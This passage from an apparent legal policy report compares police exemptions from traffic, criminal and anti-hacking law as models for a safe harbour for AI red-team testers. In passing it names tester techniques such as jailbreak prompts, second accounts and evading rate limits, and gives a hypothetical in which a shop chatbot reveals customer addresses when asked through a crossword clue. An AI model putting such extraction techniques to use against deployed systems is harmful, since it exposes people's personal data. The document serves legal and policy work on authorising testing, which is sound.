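The American toll is much higher. In *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023*, Hendrix, Martin and colleagues (2026) found 6,352 deaths in federal crash records over the 15 years, or about 423 a year. Deaths rose by 2% a year, adjusted for population and the number of crashes. The researchers think the true toll is higher, because police crash reports can miss or misclassify pursuits. Gollan and Neilson (2024), investigating for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, identified 662 people who died in chases from 2017 through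 2021 but were missing from the federal pursuit data.

The number of bystanders killed is harder to establish because Hendrix and colleagues could not fully separate suspects, officers and outsiders in their data. *Police Vehicle Pursuits, 2012-2013*, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, reports that about a third of those killed from 1996 to 2015 had no part in the pursuit. Slightly more than 1% were in the pursuing police vehicle, so more than 20 outsiders died for every person in a police car. Gollan and Neilson counted at least 551 bystanders among at least 3,336 deaths from 2017 through 2022. Injuries are far more common than deaths. In California in 2022, according to KFF Health News, nearly 12,000 pursuits killed five uninvolved bystanders and injured more than 400.

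These figures show that outsiders bear much more of the risk than the officers who decide to take it. They do not isolate the harm caused by the speed exemption, because a fleeing driver is partly or mostly to blame for most of these crashes. Nobody has compared the deaths with the crimes that pursuits prevent.

The purpose tests also seem to have a weakness, in that they can cover chases over minor offences. Of the 1,877 deaths that Gollan and Neilson examined closely, 1,562 came from pursuits that began over traffic infractions, nonviolent crimes or no crime at all. New York's section 1104 covers the pursuit of any suspected lawbreaker, whether the suspicion is of murder or of a missed stop sign. In the United States, police departments mostly decide whether a chase is worth the danger, and their policies vary widely. Stricter policies do seem to reduce pursuits. Milwaukee limited chases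 to suspected violent felons in 2010, and pursuits fell by nearly 60% the following year.

### What a rule for testers could borrow

The five questions get fairly precise answers in both places.

| Question | Britain | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the exemption? | Anyone using a vehicle for police purposes; the trained-officer standard needs prescribed training | Drivers of authorised emergency vehicles |
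| For what purpose? | Police work that the limit or the red light would be likely to hinder | An emergency operation, including the pursuit of a suspect |
| Which laws does it lift? | Speed limits, and red lights in part | Rules on parking, red lights and stop signs, speed, and direction of travel |
| What stays forbidden? | Careless and dangerous driving | Reckless disregard for safety; also ordinary negligence in any unlisted act |
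| Who checks? | Prosecutors, criminal courts and the IOPC | Courts hearing damages claims, and the officer's own department |

These rules exempt police drivers from only a short list of traffic laws, and a similar list would be useful in a safe harbour for AI testers. New York tried the opposite approach with road workers. In 1957 it exempted them from all the rules of the road while they were at work, unless a rule specifically said otherwise. The legislature had to add a duty of care in 1974 and bring back the drink-driving laws in 1987. A list for testers might name jailbreak prompts, second accounts and getting round rate limits. If courts followed *Kabir*, a tester who left extracted customer data on an unsecured laptop would be liable for ordinary negligence, because careless storage would not be on the list.

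Police drivers must meet the purpose test each time they use the exemption, and being a police officer is not enough to meet it. Likewise, a tester would have to show that each prompt or account served a specific test and that obeying the developer's rule would have hindered that test. Given the record of police chases, a rule for testers should probably also require that the test's value justify the risk to other people.

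The exemptions also leave drivers liable for harm. The British standard determines whether an officer is guilty of a crime, while New York's determines whether an injured person can collect damages. Britain's standard would be hard to copy soon because it relies on prescribed training, and AI red-teamers have no agreed training that a court could use to judge whether a tester was "competent and careful". A recklessness standard needs no such benchmark and would reassure testers more, but people hurt by a merely careless test would have to bear their own losses, as the Granaths did.

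## Undercover officers: crimes authorised in advance

A police driver decides in seconds whether to cross on red, and any check on that decision comes later. Undercover officers usually have time to plan an offence, such as buying a gun from a dealer, so the law can require someone senior to approve it beforehand. Canada, Australia and the UK all have schemes of this sort, though they differ on who should approve the crime and whether some crimes can never be approved. AI red-teamers are closer to undercover officers than to police drivers, because they generally know what they are going to try before they start.

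### Canada: from a hashish sale to the Criminal Code

The Canadian scheme grew out of a drug deal in which undercover officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police, sold 50 kilograms of hashish to John Campbell and Salvatore Shirose for $270,000 and immediately arrested them. According to the summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Campbell (J.)* (1999), the RCMP hierarchy had approved this "reverse sting", in which police pose as sellers, and government lawyers had advised that it was legal.

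The advice was wrong. The court held that the police have no general immunity for crimes they commit during an investigation, and that Parliament should decide whether to give them one. The officers were not on trial. Campbell and Shirose had raised the illegality to try to stop their own prosecution, and the court ordered a new trial limited to that issue. The ruling was therefore a greater risk to prosecutions than to officers, whereas AI testers worry about their own liability. But approval from superiors and a favourable legal opinion did not make the sale lawful, and a university's ethics board or lawyer likewise could not make a researcher's test lawful.

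Parliament responded with sections 25.1 to 25.4 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), which took effect in February 2002. A minister must first personally designate the officers who may use the power. The minister considers an officer's general duties, not a particular investigation, so a designation works much like a licence. It can carry conditions, such as an expiry date or a limit on the types of offence. The minister may designate police officers only if a civilian body can review their conduct. In an emergency, a senior official can designate an officer for up to 48 hours.

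A designated officer can commit many offences without asking anyone. The officer must be investigating crime or enforcing a federal law, and must believe on reasonable grounds that the offence is "reasonable and proportional" compared with the crime under investigation. The officer must also consider, among other things, whether there is another way to do the job. An officer who has infiltrated a car-theft ring could probably justify driving a stolen car across town at the leader's request, but she would struggle to justify stealing a car herself if she already had enough evidence for an arrest.

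More serious acts need written authorisation from a senior official, who applies the same test. These acts are committing an offence likely to cause the loss of property or serious damage to it, and directing someone else, such as an informant, to commit an offence. An officer may act without this authorisation only if getting it is not feasible and the act is necessary to protect someone's life or safety, keep an undercover identity from being exposed, or prevent the imminent destruction of evidence.

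An informant or other civilian who commits an offence at an officer's direction is also justified if he reasonably believes that the officer has the authority to direct him and that he is helping the officer enforce the law.

Some acts are never justified under these sections:

- causing death or bodily harm, either intentionally or through criminal negligence;
- wilfully trying to obstruct or pervert the course of justice;
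- violating a person's sexual integrity.

The sections also exclude most drug offences, so they would not have covered the hashish sale that led to them. Drugs fall under separate regulations, which require an officer who sells drugs to have a certificate and to be acting for a particular investigation, according to the BCCLA, a civil liberties group in British Columbia.

After committing or directing one of the more serious acts, the officer must file a written report as soon as feasible. If the act destroyed or seriously damaged someone's property, a senior official must tell that person in writing within a year. The minister can postpone the notice, for example to protect an informant or an investigation. The duty to notify doesn't cover people whom an officer merely deceived, but neither New York's nor Britain's driving exemption includes a similar duty.

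Ministers must also publish yearly figures. For 2024, the RCMP reported no emergency designations in concluded investigations, no written authorisations and no officers acting without one. The Government of Ontario's *Annual report on the law enforcement justification provisions*, which covers police services in that province, shows that in the year to January 2025 senior officials authorised property loss or damage once and authorised officers to direct another person to commit an offence four times. Over seven years, the totals were 10 and 34.

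Canadian officers may break the law undercover more often than the published figures suggest. The statute requires figures only for emergency designations and the more serious acts, so the count leaves out lesser offences that a designated officer commits on her own judgment, such as driving the stolen car. The list of annual reports in the RCMP's *Disclosure of police information* also jumps from 2016 to 2022. Neither the RCMP nor Ontario publishes, in these reports, how often officers went beyond what the law allowed.

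### Australia: permission with an expiry date

Australia's scheme also followed a case in which police had assisted a drug crime. In *Ridgeway v The Queen* (1995), an informer brought heroin into the country from Malaysia with the co-operation of the Australian Federal Police, and John Ridgeway then took delivery. The High Court ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the evidence that the heroin was imported, because the police had been party to the illegal import. Without that evidence the prosecution could not succeed. As in Canada, the judges left Parliament to decide whether to make such police conduct lawful.

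Australia's Parliament created its first scheme for controlled operations in July 1996 and replaced it in 2010 with the present one, in Part IAB of the Crimes Act 1914. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Controlled Operations Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes a "controlled operation" as one in which officers gather evidence of a serious offence, generally one that carries at least three years in prison, and in which they or others may do things that would otherwise be crimes.

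An officer must apply to a senior official of the same agency for authority for each operation. In the Australian Federal Police, this official can be the Commissioner or a Deputy Commissioner, according to Mondaq's *Undercover police in Australia laws and limitations*. The official must be satisfied that the target's crimes are serious enough to justify the operation and that the operation will not induce anyone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. The official must also consider whether an officer could do any job the plan gives to a civilian.

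The authority lists who may take part. It permits officers to engage in a general type of conduct, but it must specify the particular acts that any civilian on the list may commit.

An ordinary authority lasts up to three months and an urgent one up to seven days. Only a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is independent of the police, can extend an authority beyond three months, by up to three months at a time. The whole operation must end within 24 months. Canadian designations need not have a time limit.

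Participants who stay within the authority are not criminally responsible for what they do. The protection does not cover conduct likely to kill or seriously injure someone, sexual offences, or intentionally inducing a person to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed. For civil claims, the Act instead provides an indemnity, so the government pays if someone successfully sues a participant over authorised conduct. Such an indemnity would benefit an AI tester a good deal, because it would remove the tester's financial risk while still allowing people harmed by the test to sue.

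Agencies report to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, every six months and to the responsible minister every year. The annual reports go to Parliament after the minister has removed anything that might endanger people or operations. The Ombudsman also inspects the agencies and publishes findings on whether they obeyed the law. *Uncovering the use of undercover powers* (Anderson, 2024) covers 2023–24.

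The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, which investigates organised crime, granted only five authorities in 2024–25 and refused no applications. Tribunal members extended or otherwise varied two authorities and refused no requests to do so. NACC's *Controlled Operations* report shows that Australia's anti-corruption commission granted none. Other agencies, including the Australian Federal Police, also have the power, so these figures are a poor guide to the national total.

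The Commission's reports are in some ways more specific than Canada's. One entry records that an official granted an authority at 9:12 am on August 29, 2023, four days after the application. But the Commission left two operations out of the public report and withheld parts of the four it described.

### The UK: informants as well as officers

British agencies used criminal informants long before Parliament regulated the practice in detail. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had an internal policy that let its officers approve crimes by agents. Campaign groups challenged it, and in December 2019 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert powers, upheld the policy by three votes to two. The government then brought in the *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* to give such approvals a firm statutory basis.

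A covert human intelligence source is a person who establishes or maintains a relationship with someone for a covert purpose. The term covers undercover police officers and civilians, such as a gang member who passes information to the police. The Act therefore allows the state to make crimes by private citizens lawful if they are acting on its behalf. Canada and Australia can protect civilians too, but both treat them as helpers in an officer's operation, whereas UK operations are often built around the civilian source.

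Section 29B of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, which the 2021 Act inserted, grants the power to approve crimes. Police forces, the intelligence services and the armed forces have this power, as do less obvious bodies such as the Environment Agency, the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission.

A designated official in one of these bodies first has to authorise the use of the source, and can then issue a "criminal conduct authorisation". The official must believe that the crime is proportionate to its aim and necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. The official must also consider whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. The Act does not require this belief to be reasonable, as barristers at Mountford Chambers point out, whereas Canada's does.

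The authorisation covers only the activities, source and investigation that it specifies or describes. Conduct within those limits is lawful for all purposes, which makes this an exemption, whereas Ontario's government describes the Canadian protection as a defence. An authorisation can also block a victim's civil claim. Parliament softened this by letting victims apply to the state's compensation scheme for violent crime as though the authorisation did not exist.

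Within seven days of granting an authorisation, the official must notify a Judicial Commissioner, a senior or retired judge who oversees covert powers, of the grounds and the crimes authorised. The source may already have committed the crime by then, and the judge has no power to refuse the authorisation. By contrast, Judicial Commissioners can reject warrants to hack into a suspect's computer, and they rejected eight in 2024.

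Extra rules protect children and vulnerable adults who act as sources. An official may approve a crime by someone under 18 only in exceptional circumstances, after assessing the risks, and only if no harm to the child is reasonably foreseeable. The approval lasts four months instead of twelve.

### Should the law list forbidden crimes?

Unlike Canada's and Australia's laws, the 2021 Act does not list crimes that officials may never authorise. Its closest equivalent is a ban on authorising a source under 16 to commit crimes in connection with spying on their own parent. The minister can prohibit other types of conduct by order, but does not have to.

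The government's main reason for not listing forbidden crimes was that a list would help criminals unmask informants. If the law barred sources from ever committing a serious assault, for example, a gang could order every new member to commit one and suspect anyone who refused. Ministers added that the Human Rights Act, which binds all bodies that can grant an authorisation, already rules out the worst crimes.

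Critics, including Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, replied that Canada has had a published list for years and its police still run informants. They also doubted that the Human Rights Act was a reliable limit. If the Act did forbid murder and torture, a gang could work that out without a list, so publishing one would reveal little. The House of Lords voted to add a list, and the House of Commons removed it.

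The government's claim is hard to test, because a police force would be unlikely to announce that its informant had been exposed in this way. But the critics seem to have the stronger argument about the gravest crimes, since a gang can already guess that the police will not approve a murder. The government's reasoning is more persuasive for moderately serious offences, such as a beating, where a gang would learn something from a published rule.

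The objection mostly does not apply to AI testing. Testers do not have to commit crimes to prove their loyalty to an AI model, so a public list of forbidden tests would not expose anybody. Its one drawback is that developers would know which harms outsiders could not lawfully test for, and might take less care to prevent them.

### British numbers and breaches

The UK publishes much more about breaches than Canada does. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), where the Judicial Commissioners work, inspects the agencies and reports every year. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 739 criminal conduct authorisations in 2024, although a table in the same report gives 658. Agencies notified the commissioners of 1,018 authorised individuals. An authorisation can cover several people, and an undercover officer can work on several operations.

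Five years earlier, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* had said that law enforcement "very infrequently" authorised sources to commit crimes. The two reports do not necessarily show that sources now commit more crimes. Some authorised crimes are very mild. Most law enforcement agencies that run informants authorise them not to declare their police payments when claiming certain state benefits, because declaring the money could reveal what they do. Other authorisations mainly let sources acquire guns, drugs or stolen goods. The total is hard to interpret because the figures do not separate the benefit authorisations from the others.

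Inspectors visited every undercover police unit in 2024 and found good compliance overall, though they made 17 recommendations. Some authorisations described the planned crime only in general terms, although official guidance requires clear limits so that the source knows what is allowed. A few notices reached the commissioners late.

Police, prisons, councils and other bodies outside the intelligence services recorded 14 errors involving sources, down from 43 in 2023. The intelligence agencies recorded 17, up from six. These figures cover every kind of mistake in handling sources. Outside the intelligence services, the most common was failing to notice that an informal contact had become a source and needed authorisation. In a small number of cases, sources committed crimes that nobody had authorised. IPCO does not disclose what those crimes were.

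None of these errors counted as "serious", which in law means that the error caused someone significant harm or prejudice and that telling them is in the public interest. IPCO has to notify people only of serious errors, so it had no duty to tell anyone affected. By contrast, a Canadian whose property an officer destroys is entitled to notice even if the officer did everything correctly.

The low error rate also depends on agencies' honesty, because they report most of their own mistakes. IPCO takes this as a sign of a healthy culture, and it may well be, but an inspector who relies on self-reporting can easily miss an organisation that does not know it should be reporting.

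The housing ministry was such an organisation. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, the government pressed building owners to replace dangerous cladding, and a unit in the ministry investigated those who had not. In 2022 and 2023 it hired outside contractors to collect intelligence. The contractors instructed intermediaries, who used a cover story to get information from 17 people who knew about the leasehold property industry. Neither the intermediaries nor the people they spoke to knew that the client was a government department.

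This amounted to using covert sources, which the ministry had not authorised and had no policies for doing. It could not have given a valid authorisation, because the relevant regulations had never specified which of its officials could sign one. Staff raised concerns in July 2023, and the ministry told IPCO in late October, almost a year after the first operation had ended. The ministry held so little information about what had happened that IPCO's investigators had to get records from the contractors.

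The case involved unauthorised deception, not authorised crimes, and the ministry never used the information operationally. It is still a warning for AI testing, where developers and governments also hire outside firms, which may subcontract the work. If a safe harbour protects people who act for an authorised body, that body has to know what its subcontractors are doing.

The overseers sometimes struggle to get information they ask for. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, which no public authority had done before. A new Foreign Secretary released them in September 2024. The annual report also leaves out the case of an MI5 informant known as Agent X, on which the High Court ruled in July 2025. The Commissioner has promised to cover it in the report for 2025.

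### Prior approval for AI tests

| Question | Canada | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Officers whom a minister has designated, and people they direct | Officers and civilians listed in an authority | Undercover officers and civilian sources |
| For what purpose? | Investigating crime or enforcing federal law | Gathering evidence of serious offences | National security, preventing or detecting crime or disorder, economic well-being |
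| Which laws does it lift? | Most criminal offences; separate rules for drugs | Federal, state and territory offences within the authority; the government pays civil claims | Any offence that the authorisation describes, and most civil liability |
| What stays forbidden? | Causing death or bodily harm, obstructing justice, sexual violation | Conduct likely to kill or seriously injure, sexual offences, inducing new crimes | No general list; the crime must be necessary and proportionate |
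| Who checks? | Senior officials approve graver acts; a civilian body can review conduct | A tribunal member after three months; the Ombudsman | A Judicial Commissioner receives notice within seven days; IPCO inspects |

Canada's division between lesser and graver acts looks the most practical for AI red-teamers, because a single project can involve thousands of prompts and no official could approve each one. Under a Canadian-style rule, a public body would designate testers based on their work. Those testers could then send jailbreak prompts or open second accounts on their own judgment, as long as the test was reasonable and proportionate. They would need written permission for anything likely to damage someone else's property or expose personal data. The weakness is that nobody would count the lesser acts unless the law required testers to keep a log, which most could do easily because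 software can record every prompt automatically.

Broad approvals carry their own risk. British agencies may use a single authorisation for many informants who don't declare their payments, and IPCO has warned them not to treat such authorisations as mere administration. An approval for a laboratory to "test frontier models for safety" would carry the same risk. Australia's rule for civilians, which requires the authority to specify the particular acts, would suit the riskier tests better.

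Some of the police rules would not make sense for testers. Australia's ban on inducing new crimes protects people the police might tempt into offending, whereas a red-teamer's job is to induce a model to misbehave. Testers also have less need for secrecy than police, who delay notices and cut passages from reports to protect informants and live investigations. A tester may need to keep a flaw quiet until the developer has fixed it, but after that there is usually little reason to withhold details of the test from the public or from anyone it harmed.

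All three countries protect civilians only when they work for the state. A similar scheme might cover a contractor testing models for a government institute, but it would not cover an academic who tests a chatbot without being asked by an official. The academic would have to apply to a public body for approval, and Britain has since created a ministerial authorisation for one group of AI testers. Having to apply would make the academic somewhat less independent, since the government could refuse tests that might embarrass it or a company it favours. A right to appeal to a tribunal would reduce that risk.

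Somebody would also have to pay for the checking. IPCO oversees some 600 public authorities with a wide range of covert powers, and its budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO warns in its report that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. A scheme for AI testers would be far smaller, but its inspectors would need to understand both the law and the models, and the scheme would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

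## Immunity judged after the event: qualified immunity and federal officers

An undercover officer with a written authorisation knows beforehand that the planned crime is lawful. Two American doctrines give officers no such assurance, because a court decides whether the case can continue only after somebody sues or prosecutes. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages for violating people's constitutional rights. Supremacy Clause immunity protects federal officers from prosecution by the states. Both would be poor models for protecting AI testers, though many American readers will think of them first when they hear that police may break the law.

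### The "clearly established" test

A federal statute of 1871, now known as Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. It does not mention immunity, which the Supreme Court added later. *Pierson v. Ray* (1967) arose after police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested clergymen who had tried to use a segregated waiting room at a bus terminal. The Court held that the officers had a defence if they had acted in good faith and with probable cause. Otherwise, it reasoned, an officer would have to choose between neglecting his duty and paying damages for an arrest.

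Good faith depended on what the officer had been thinking, which was hard to settle without a trial. The Supreme Court dropped that inquiry in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982). Ernest Fitzgerald, who had told Congress about cost overruns at the Air Force, alleged that two of President Nixon's aides had conspired to get him fired. The Court held that officials are immune, whatever their motives, unless they violate a "clearly established" right that a reasonable person would have known about. Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl (2024) point out in *Unaccountable* that the doctrine can therefore protect officials who violate the Constitution deliberately or maliciously. They wrote for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against the doctrine.

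Later decisions gave officials more protection. *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987) required the right to be clear in the particular circumstances, so a plaintiff cannot rely on the general right against unreasonable searches. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have also been free to dismiss a claim because no earlier case settled the point. They need not decide whether the official violated the Constitution, and if they don't, the next plaintiff has no precedent to cite either.

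The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026) shows how closely an earlier case has to match the facts at hand. In January 2015, Shela Linton joined a sit-in at Vermont's state capitol and refused to leave when the building closed. Sergeant Jacob Zorn twisted her arm behind her back, told her to stand up, warned that he would use more pain, and then lifted her while pressing on her wrist. She alleged that the arrest permanently damaged her wrist and shoulder and caused post-traumatic stress disorder.

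A federal appeals court ruled that a jury should hear Linton's claim. In 2004 the same court had let protesters sue police who lifted them by their wrists in a similar way, and it thought that decision had made the law clear. The Supreme Court disagreed, because in 2004 the appeals court had said only that a jury could find the force excessive, and nothing indicated that the officers in that case had given a warning first. Linton lost her claim against Zorn without a trial, more than 11 years after the arrest.

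Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the police in the earlier case had also tried persuasion first, and that Zorn had started twisting Linton's arm before he warned her. She thought the majority was in effect demanding an identical case. The Court did not decide whether Zorn had used excessive force, so a later protester with the same injury may face the same obstacle.

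A prosecutor could still have charged Zorn with assault, whereas the Canadian, Australian and British schemes for undercover officers protect against criminal liability.

### How often the doctrine defeats a lawsuit

Qualified immunity ends fewer lawsuits than is commonly assumed. Joanna Schwartz, in *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), examined the court records of 1,183 lawsuits that civilians filed against state and local police in 2011 and 2012, in five federal court districts in Texas, Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. The defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of the suits, and courts dismissed 38 of those (3.9%) on that ground. Only seven of the 38 ended at the earliest stage, on a motion to dismiss, although the Supreme Court wants the doctrine to spare officials the burden of gathering evidence and standing trial.

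Many more suits failed for reasons other than qualified immunity. Schwartz later predicted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that abolishing the doctrine would not dramatically change how often plaintiffs win.

Court records leave out people who never sued, so Schwartz (2020), in *Qualified Immunity’s Selection Effects*, surveyed 94 lawyers and interviewed 35 to find out whether qualified immunity kept weak cases from being filed. Most of the lawyers did not reliably turn down cases that were vulnerable to a qualified immunity defence.

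The doctrine looks much more powerful on appeal. Tiezzi and colleagues used software to classify federal appeals from 2010 through 2020 and found at least 5,526 that raised qualified immunity. The government side won 59% outright and plaintiffs won 24%. These figures are compatible with Schwartz's because she counted all suits against police in her districts, while Tiezzi and colleagues counted only appeals in which immunity was already at issue. The government side can also win an appeal on other grounds, so the 59% overstates the effect of immunity alone.

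The defence can slow a case down even when it fails. Officials can appeal immediately if a judge refuses them immunity, while most defendants must wait for a final judgment. The median lawsuit in Tiezzi and colleagues' data lasted three years and two months, 23% longer than the typical federal civil suit on appeal.

### Hesitant officers and uncompensated victims

Defenders of immunity worry that the threat of lawsuits would make officers hesitate when they need to act, and would put people off public service. New York's judges made a similar argument for holding police drivers liable only for reckless disregard.

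The argument is most persuasive for officers who have seconds to decide whether to use force. But only 23% of the appeals that Tiezzi and colleagues studied involved police accused of excessive force. In a sample of 125 appeals over free speech and other First Amendment rights, 59% involved allegations of planned retaliation. AI testers usually have time to plan and take advice, so this part of the argument does not help them much.

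Employers almost always pay what police officers owe to plaintiffs, which weakens the argument that officers need protection from financial ruin. Schwartz found in an earlier study that officers in 44 large jurisdictions contributed about 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs received. The argument is stronger for independent AI testers, who may have no employer to pay for them.

The doctrine mainly harms people like Linton, who may get nothing even if an officer violated their rights. Critics also doubt that it gives officers useful guidance. Tiezzi and colleagues cite research on police training which suggests that officers learn little or nothing about the court decisions that are supposed to put them on notice. As for the doctrine's benefits, Schwartz notes that the Supreme Court has relied on no empirical evidence that it spares officials the burdens of litigation. Nobody seems to know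 how much more officers would hesitate without it.

Some states have tried to compensate victims without bankrupting officers. Colorado's Senate Bill 217 of 2020 lets people sue police in state court for violating the state constitution, and qualified immunity is not a defence. The employer normally pays, but if it finds that the officer did not act on a good-faith and reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, the officer must pay 5% of the judgment or $25,000, whichever is less. New Mexico's Civil Rights Act of 2021 also excludes the defence, but victims sue the public body instead of the officer. Neither law affects federal claims.

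Colorado's approach, like Australia's indemnity for undercover operations, seems better suited to AI testing than qualified immunity. However, an independent tester would need a university, an insurer or a public fund to take the employer's place.

### When states prosecute federal officers

Supremacy Clause immunity comes from the part of the US Constitution that puts federal law above state law. It began with *In re Neagle* (1890). David Neagle, a deputy federal marshal, was guarding Supreme Court Justice Stephen Field when he shot and killed a man who attacked Field. The man was unarmed, though Neagle did not know it. The Supreme Court held that California could not prosecute Neagle.

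Vladeck's *When Can States Prosecute Federal Officers?* sets out the two-part test that courts draw from the case. Federal law must have authorised the officer's act, and the officer must have done no more than was "necessary and proper". Most courts now take the second part to require an objectively reasonable basis for thinking the act necessary. A federal appeals court adopted this version in 2006 but left open whether an officer could commit a serious state crime to enforce a trivial federal policy. Canada resolves that question for undercover officers by requiring the offence to be proportionate to the crime under investigation.

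Federal judges can read "necessary" generously, as a case from Oregon shows. In 2023 Samuel Landis, an agent of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), drove through a stop sign in Salem and killed a cyclist, Marganne Allen. He was helping to watch a suspected fentanyl trafficker, in what Columbia Gorge News describes as a non-emergency operation. Oregon charged him with criminally negligent homicide. The trial judge's *Opinion & Order* (2025) called the death a tragic and avoidable accident, but held that running the stop sign was necessary and proper to Landis's duties.

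The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal in December, in a decision that does not set a precedent. According to Right Now Oregon's *Oregon DOJ ends appeal effort in case of DEA agent* (2026), the state then decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Landis never stood trial, whereas an English court convicted the officer who fatally injured a motorcycle passenger, even though the officer was answering an emergency call.

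Law professor Michael Mannheimer thinks courts have stretched *Neagle* too far. In a brief that the Constitutional Accountability Center filed for him in the Landis case, he argued that a federal court should stop a state prosecution only if the evidence could not support a conviction. In *Harmonizing Federal Immunities*, Ranjan (2023) questions why a federal officer should escape prosecution for conduct that would make a state officer guilty. The usual answer is that a state hostile to a federal policy could otherwise prosecute the people who carry it out. That is a good reason to protect officers from prosecutions that target federal policy, but Oregon was enforcing an ordinary law against negligent homicide.

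The dispute has since become much more political. In 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House official, told Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers that they had federal immunity while carrying out their duties. Vladeck argues that this is wrong because the federal government can prosecute them, and states sometimes can too.

Two cases in Minnesota may test the limits of federal officers' immunity. In April 2026, prosecutors in Hennepin County charged ICE officer Gregory Morgan with pointing his gun at two people in another car on a highway (Silverman, *Top DHS Lawyer Slams States Prosecuting ICE Agents*). Morgan says their car swerved into his path and that he feared for his safety. He moved the case to federal court, and in October a judge heard two days of evidence on whether it should stay there (Blume, 2026, *ICE agent’s legal fate now rests with judge after emotional testimony*).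 If it does, his lawyers plan to claim Supremacy Clause immunity.

The same prosecutors charged another ICE officer, Christian Castro, with assault, alleging that he shot a man in the leg through the front door of a home. Castro also faces federal charges of lying to the FBI about the shooting, to which he has pleaded not guilty. Supremacy Clause immunity is no defence to federal charges. In August a federal judge refused to order the governor of Texas to extradite Castro to Minnesota immediately, The Jerusalem Post reported.

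According to Vladeck, the federal government has long argued that people harmed by immigration officers do not need a right to damages, because the threat of prosecution keeps officers within the law. That argument fails if federal prosecutors bring few cases and courts block the states' cases.

### Why new testing methods would get too much protection

| Question | Qualified immunity | Supremacy Clause immunity |
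|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Government officials | Federal officers |
| For what purpose? | Official duties | Duties under federal law |
| Which laws does it lift? | None; it blocks damages for constitutional violations | State criminal law |
| What stays forbidden? | Violating clearly established rights; all crimes | Acts without federal authority or beyond what seemed reasonably necessary; federal crimes |
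| Who checks? | The judge in the damages case, then appeals courts | Usually a federal judge, before any trial |

Private AI testers cannot use either doctrine as it stands. The Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to private citizens in *Wyatt v. Cole* (1992), although in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) it granted it to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. A contractor who tests models for a public agency might therefore qualify, but only against constitutional claims, and testers usually worry more about other legal risks. Supremacy Clause immunity could be more useful to government testers. If a state charged GAO's staff over their covert tests of chatbots, for example, the staff could argue that federal law authorised the work.

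Congress could write a similar rule for private testers, making them liable for damages only if an earlier case had clearly established that the test was unlawful. Suppose a tester finds that a shop's chatbot reveals customers' addresses when asked in the form of a crossword clue. She needs three addresses to prove the flaw, but she downloads 10,000 and leaves them on an unsecured laptop, which a thief takes. A customer who sues her would have to find an earlier case with similar facts. Cases about scraping or stolen passwords would probably not be close enough, since a warning was enough to distinguish *Zorn* from the 2004 case. The tester would then escape liability despite taking far more data than she needed.

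The rule would therefore protect testers most when their methods were newest, which is when the risks to other people are hardest to predict. The law might also remain unsettled, because courts could dismiss each case without saying whether the test was lawful. A case that took three years might concern an attack that no longer worked on any current model. Testers would learn little from such rulings about what they could safely do.

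Where precedent did exist, protection could vary by region. A tester who ignored a cease-and-desist letter might lose immunity in California, because of the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Power Ventures*, but keep it in a region without a similar precedent.

The rule would not protect testers from criminal charges or account closures. The rule of lenity already gives defendants some help with unclear criminal statutes, and the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. A court that applies lenity decides what the statute covers, so later testers can rely on the answer, whereas a court that finds the law was not clearly established can leave that question open.

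The reasonableness test from the federal-officer cases would be easier to adapt. A court could ask whether the tester had objectively reasonable grounds for thinking each risky step was necessary, and whether the likely harm was proportionate to the value of the work. The tester with the crossword clue could probably justify taking three addresses, but not 10,000. The reasonableness test would work for new methods that no earlier case had covered, though a judge could still disagree with the tester years later. Written approval for the riskiest work would reduce that uncertainty.

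## Police hacking: exemptions in anti-hacking law, and whether private firms can share them

Police who break into a suspect's computer usually have a warrant. Without one, they could be committing the same offences that AI testers worry about, so of the police exemptions, the one for hacking is closest to the testers' problem. The main American and British anti-hacking laws both exempt police hacking, but only where another law already permits it. Since August 2026 the US government has been setting up a programme in which private companies would hack foreign criminals on its behalf. If the police can share their exemption with a company, a government might be able to extend it to AI testers too.

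### What the CFAA exempts

Under section 1030(f), the CFAA "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of federal, state and local law enforcement agencies or federal intelligence agencies. An FBI agent who hacks a suspect's laptop under a valid warrant therefore commits no CFAA offence. The suspect should have no CFAA claim for damages either, because people can sue under the Act only over violations of it.

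Section 1030(f) exempts only "lawfully authorized" activity. It does not itself authorize hacking, so an agency has to get permission elsewhere, usually from a warrant and sometimes from the owner's consent. Suppose a detective suspects her neighbour of fraud and guesses the password to his email account without the warrant she needs. The exemption would not protect her, even though she works for a law enforcement agency and is arguably investigating a crime. Britain's speed-limit exemption is more generous, because a police driver who meets its test needs no separate permission to speed.

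Courts have said very little about section 1030(f). *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) explains that law enforcement agencies have usually had a court's authorisation, worked with foreign partners, or both when disabling networks of hijacked computers or removing malicious software. Judges have therefore not had to decide how far the exemption itself extends.

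### Britain's exemption and its warrants

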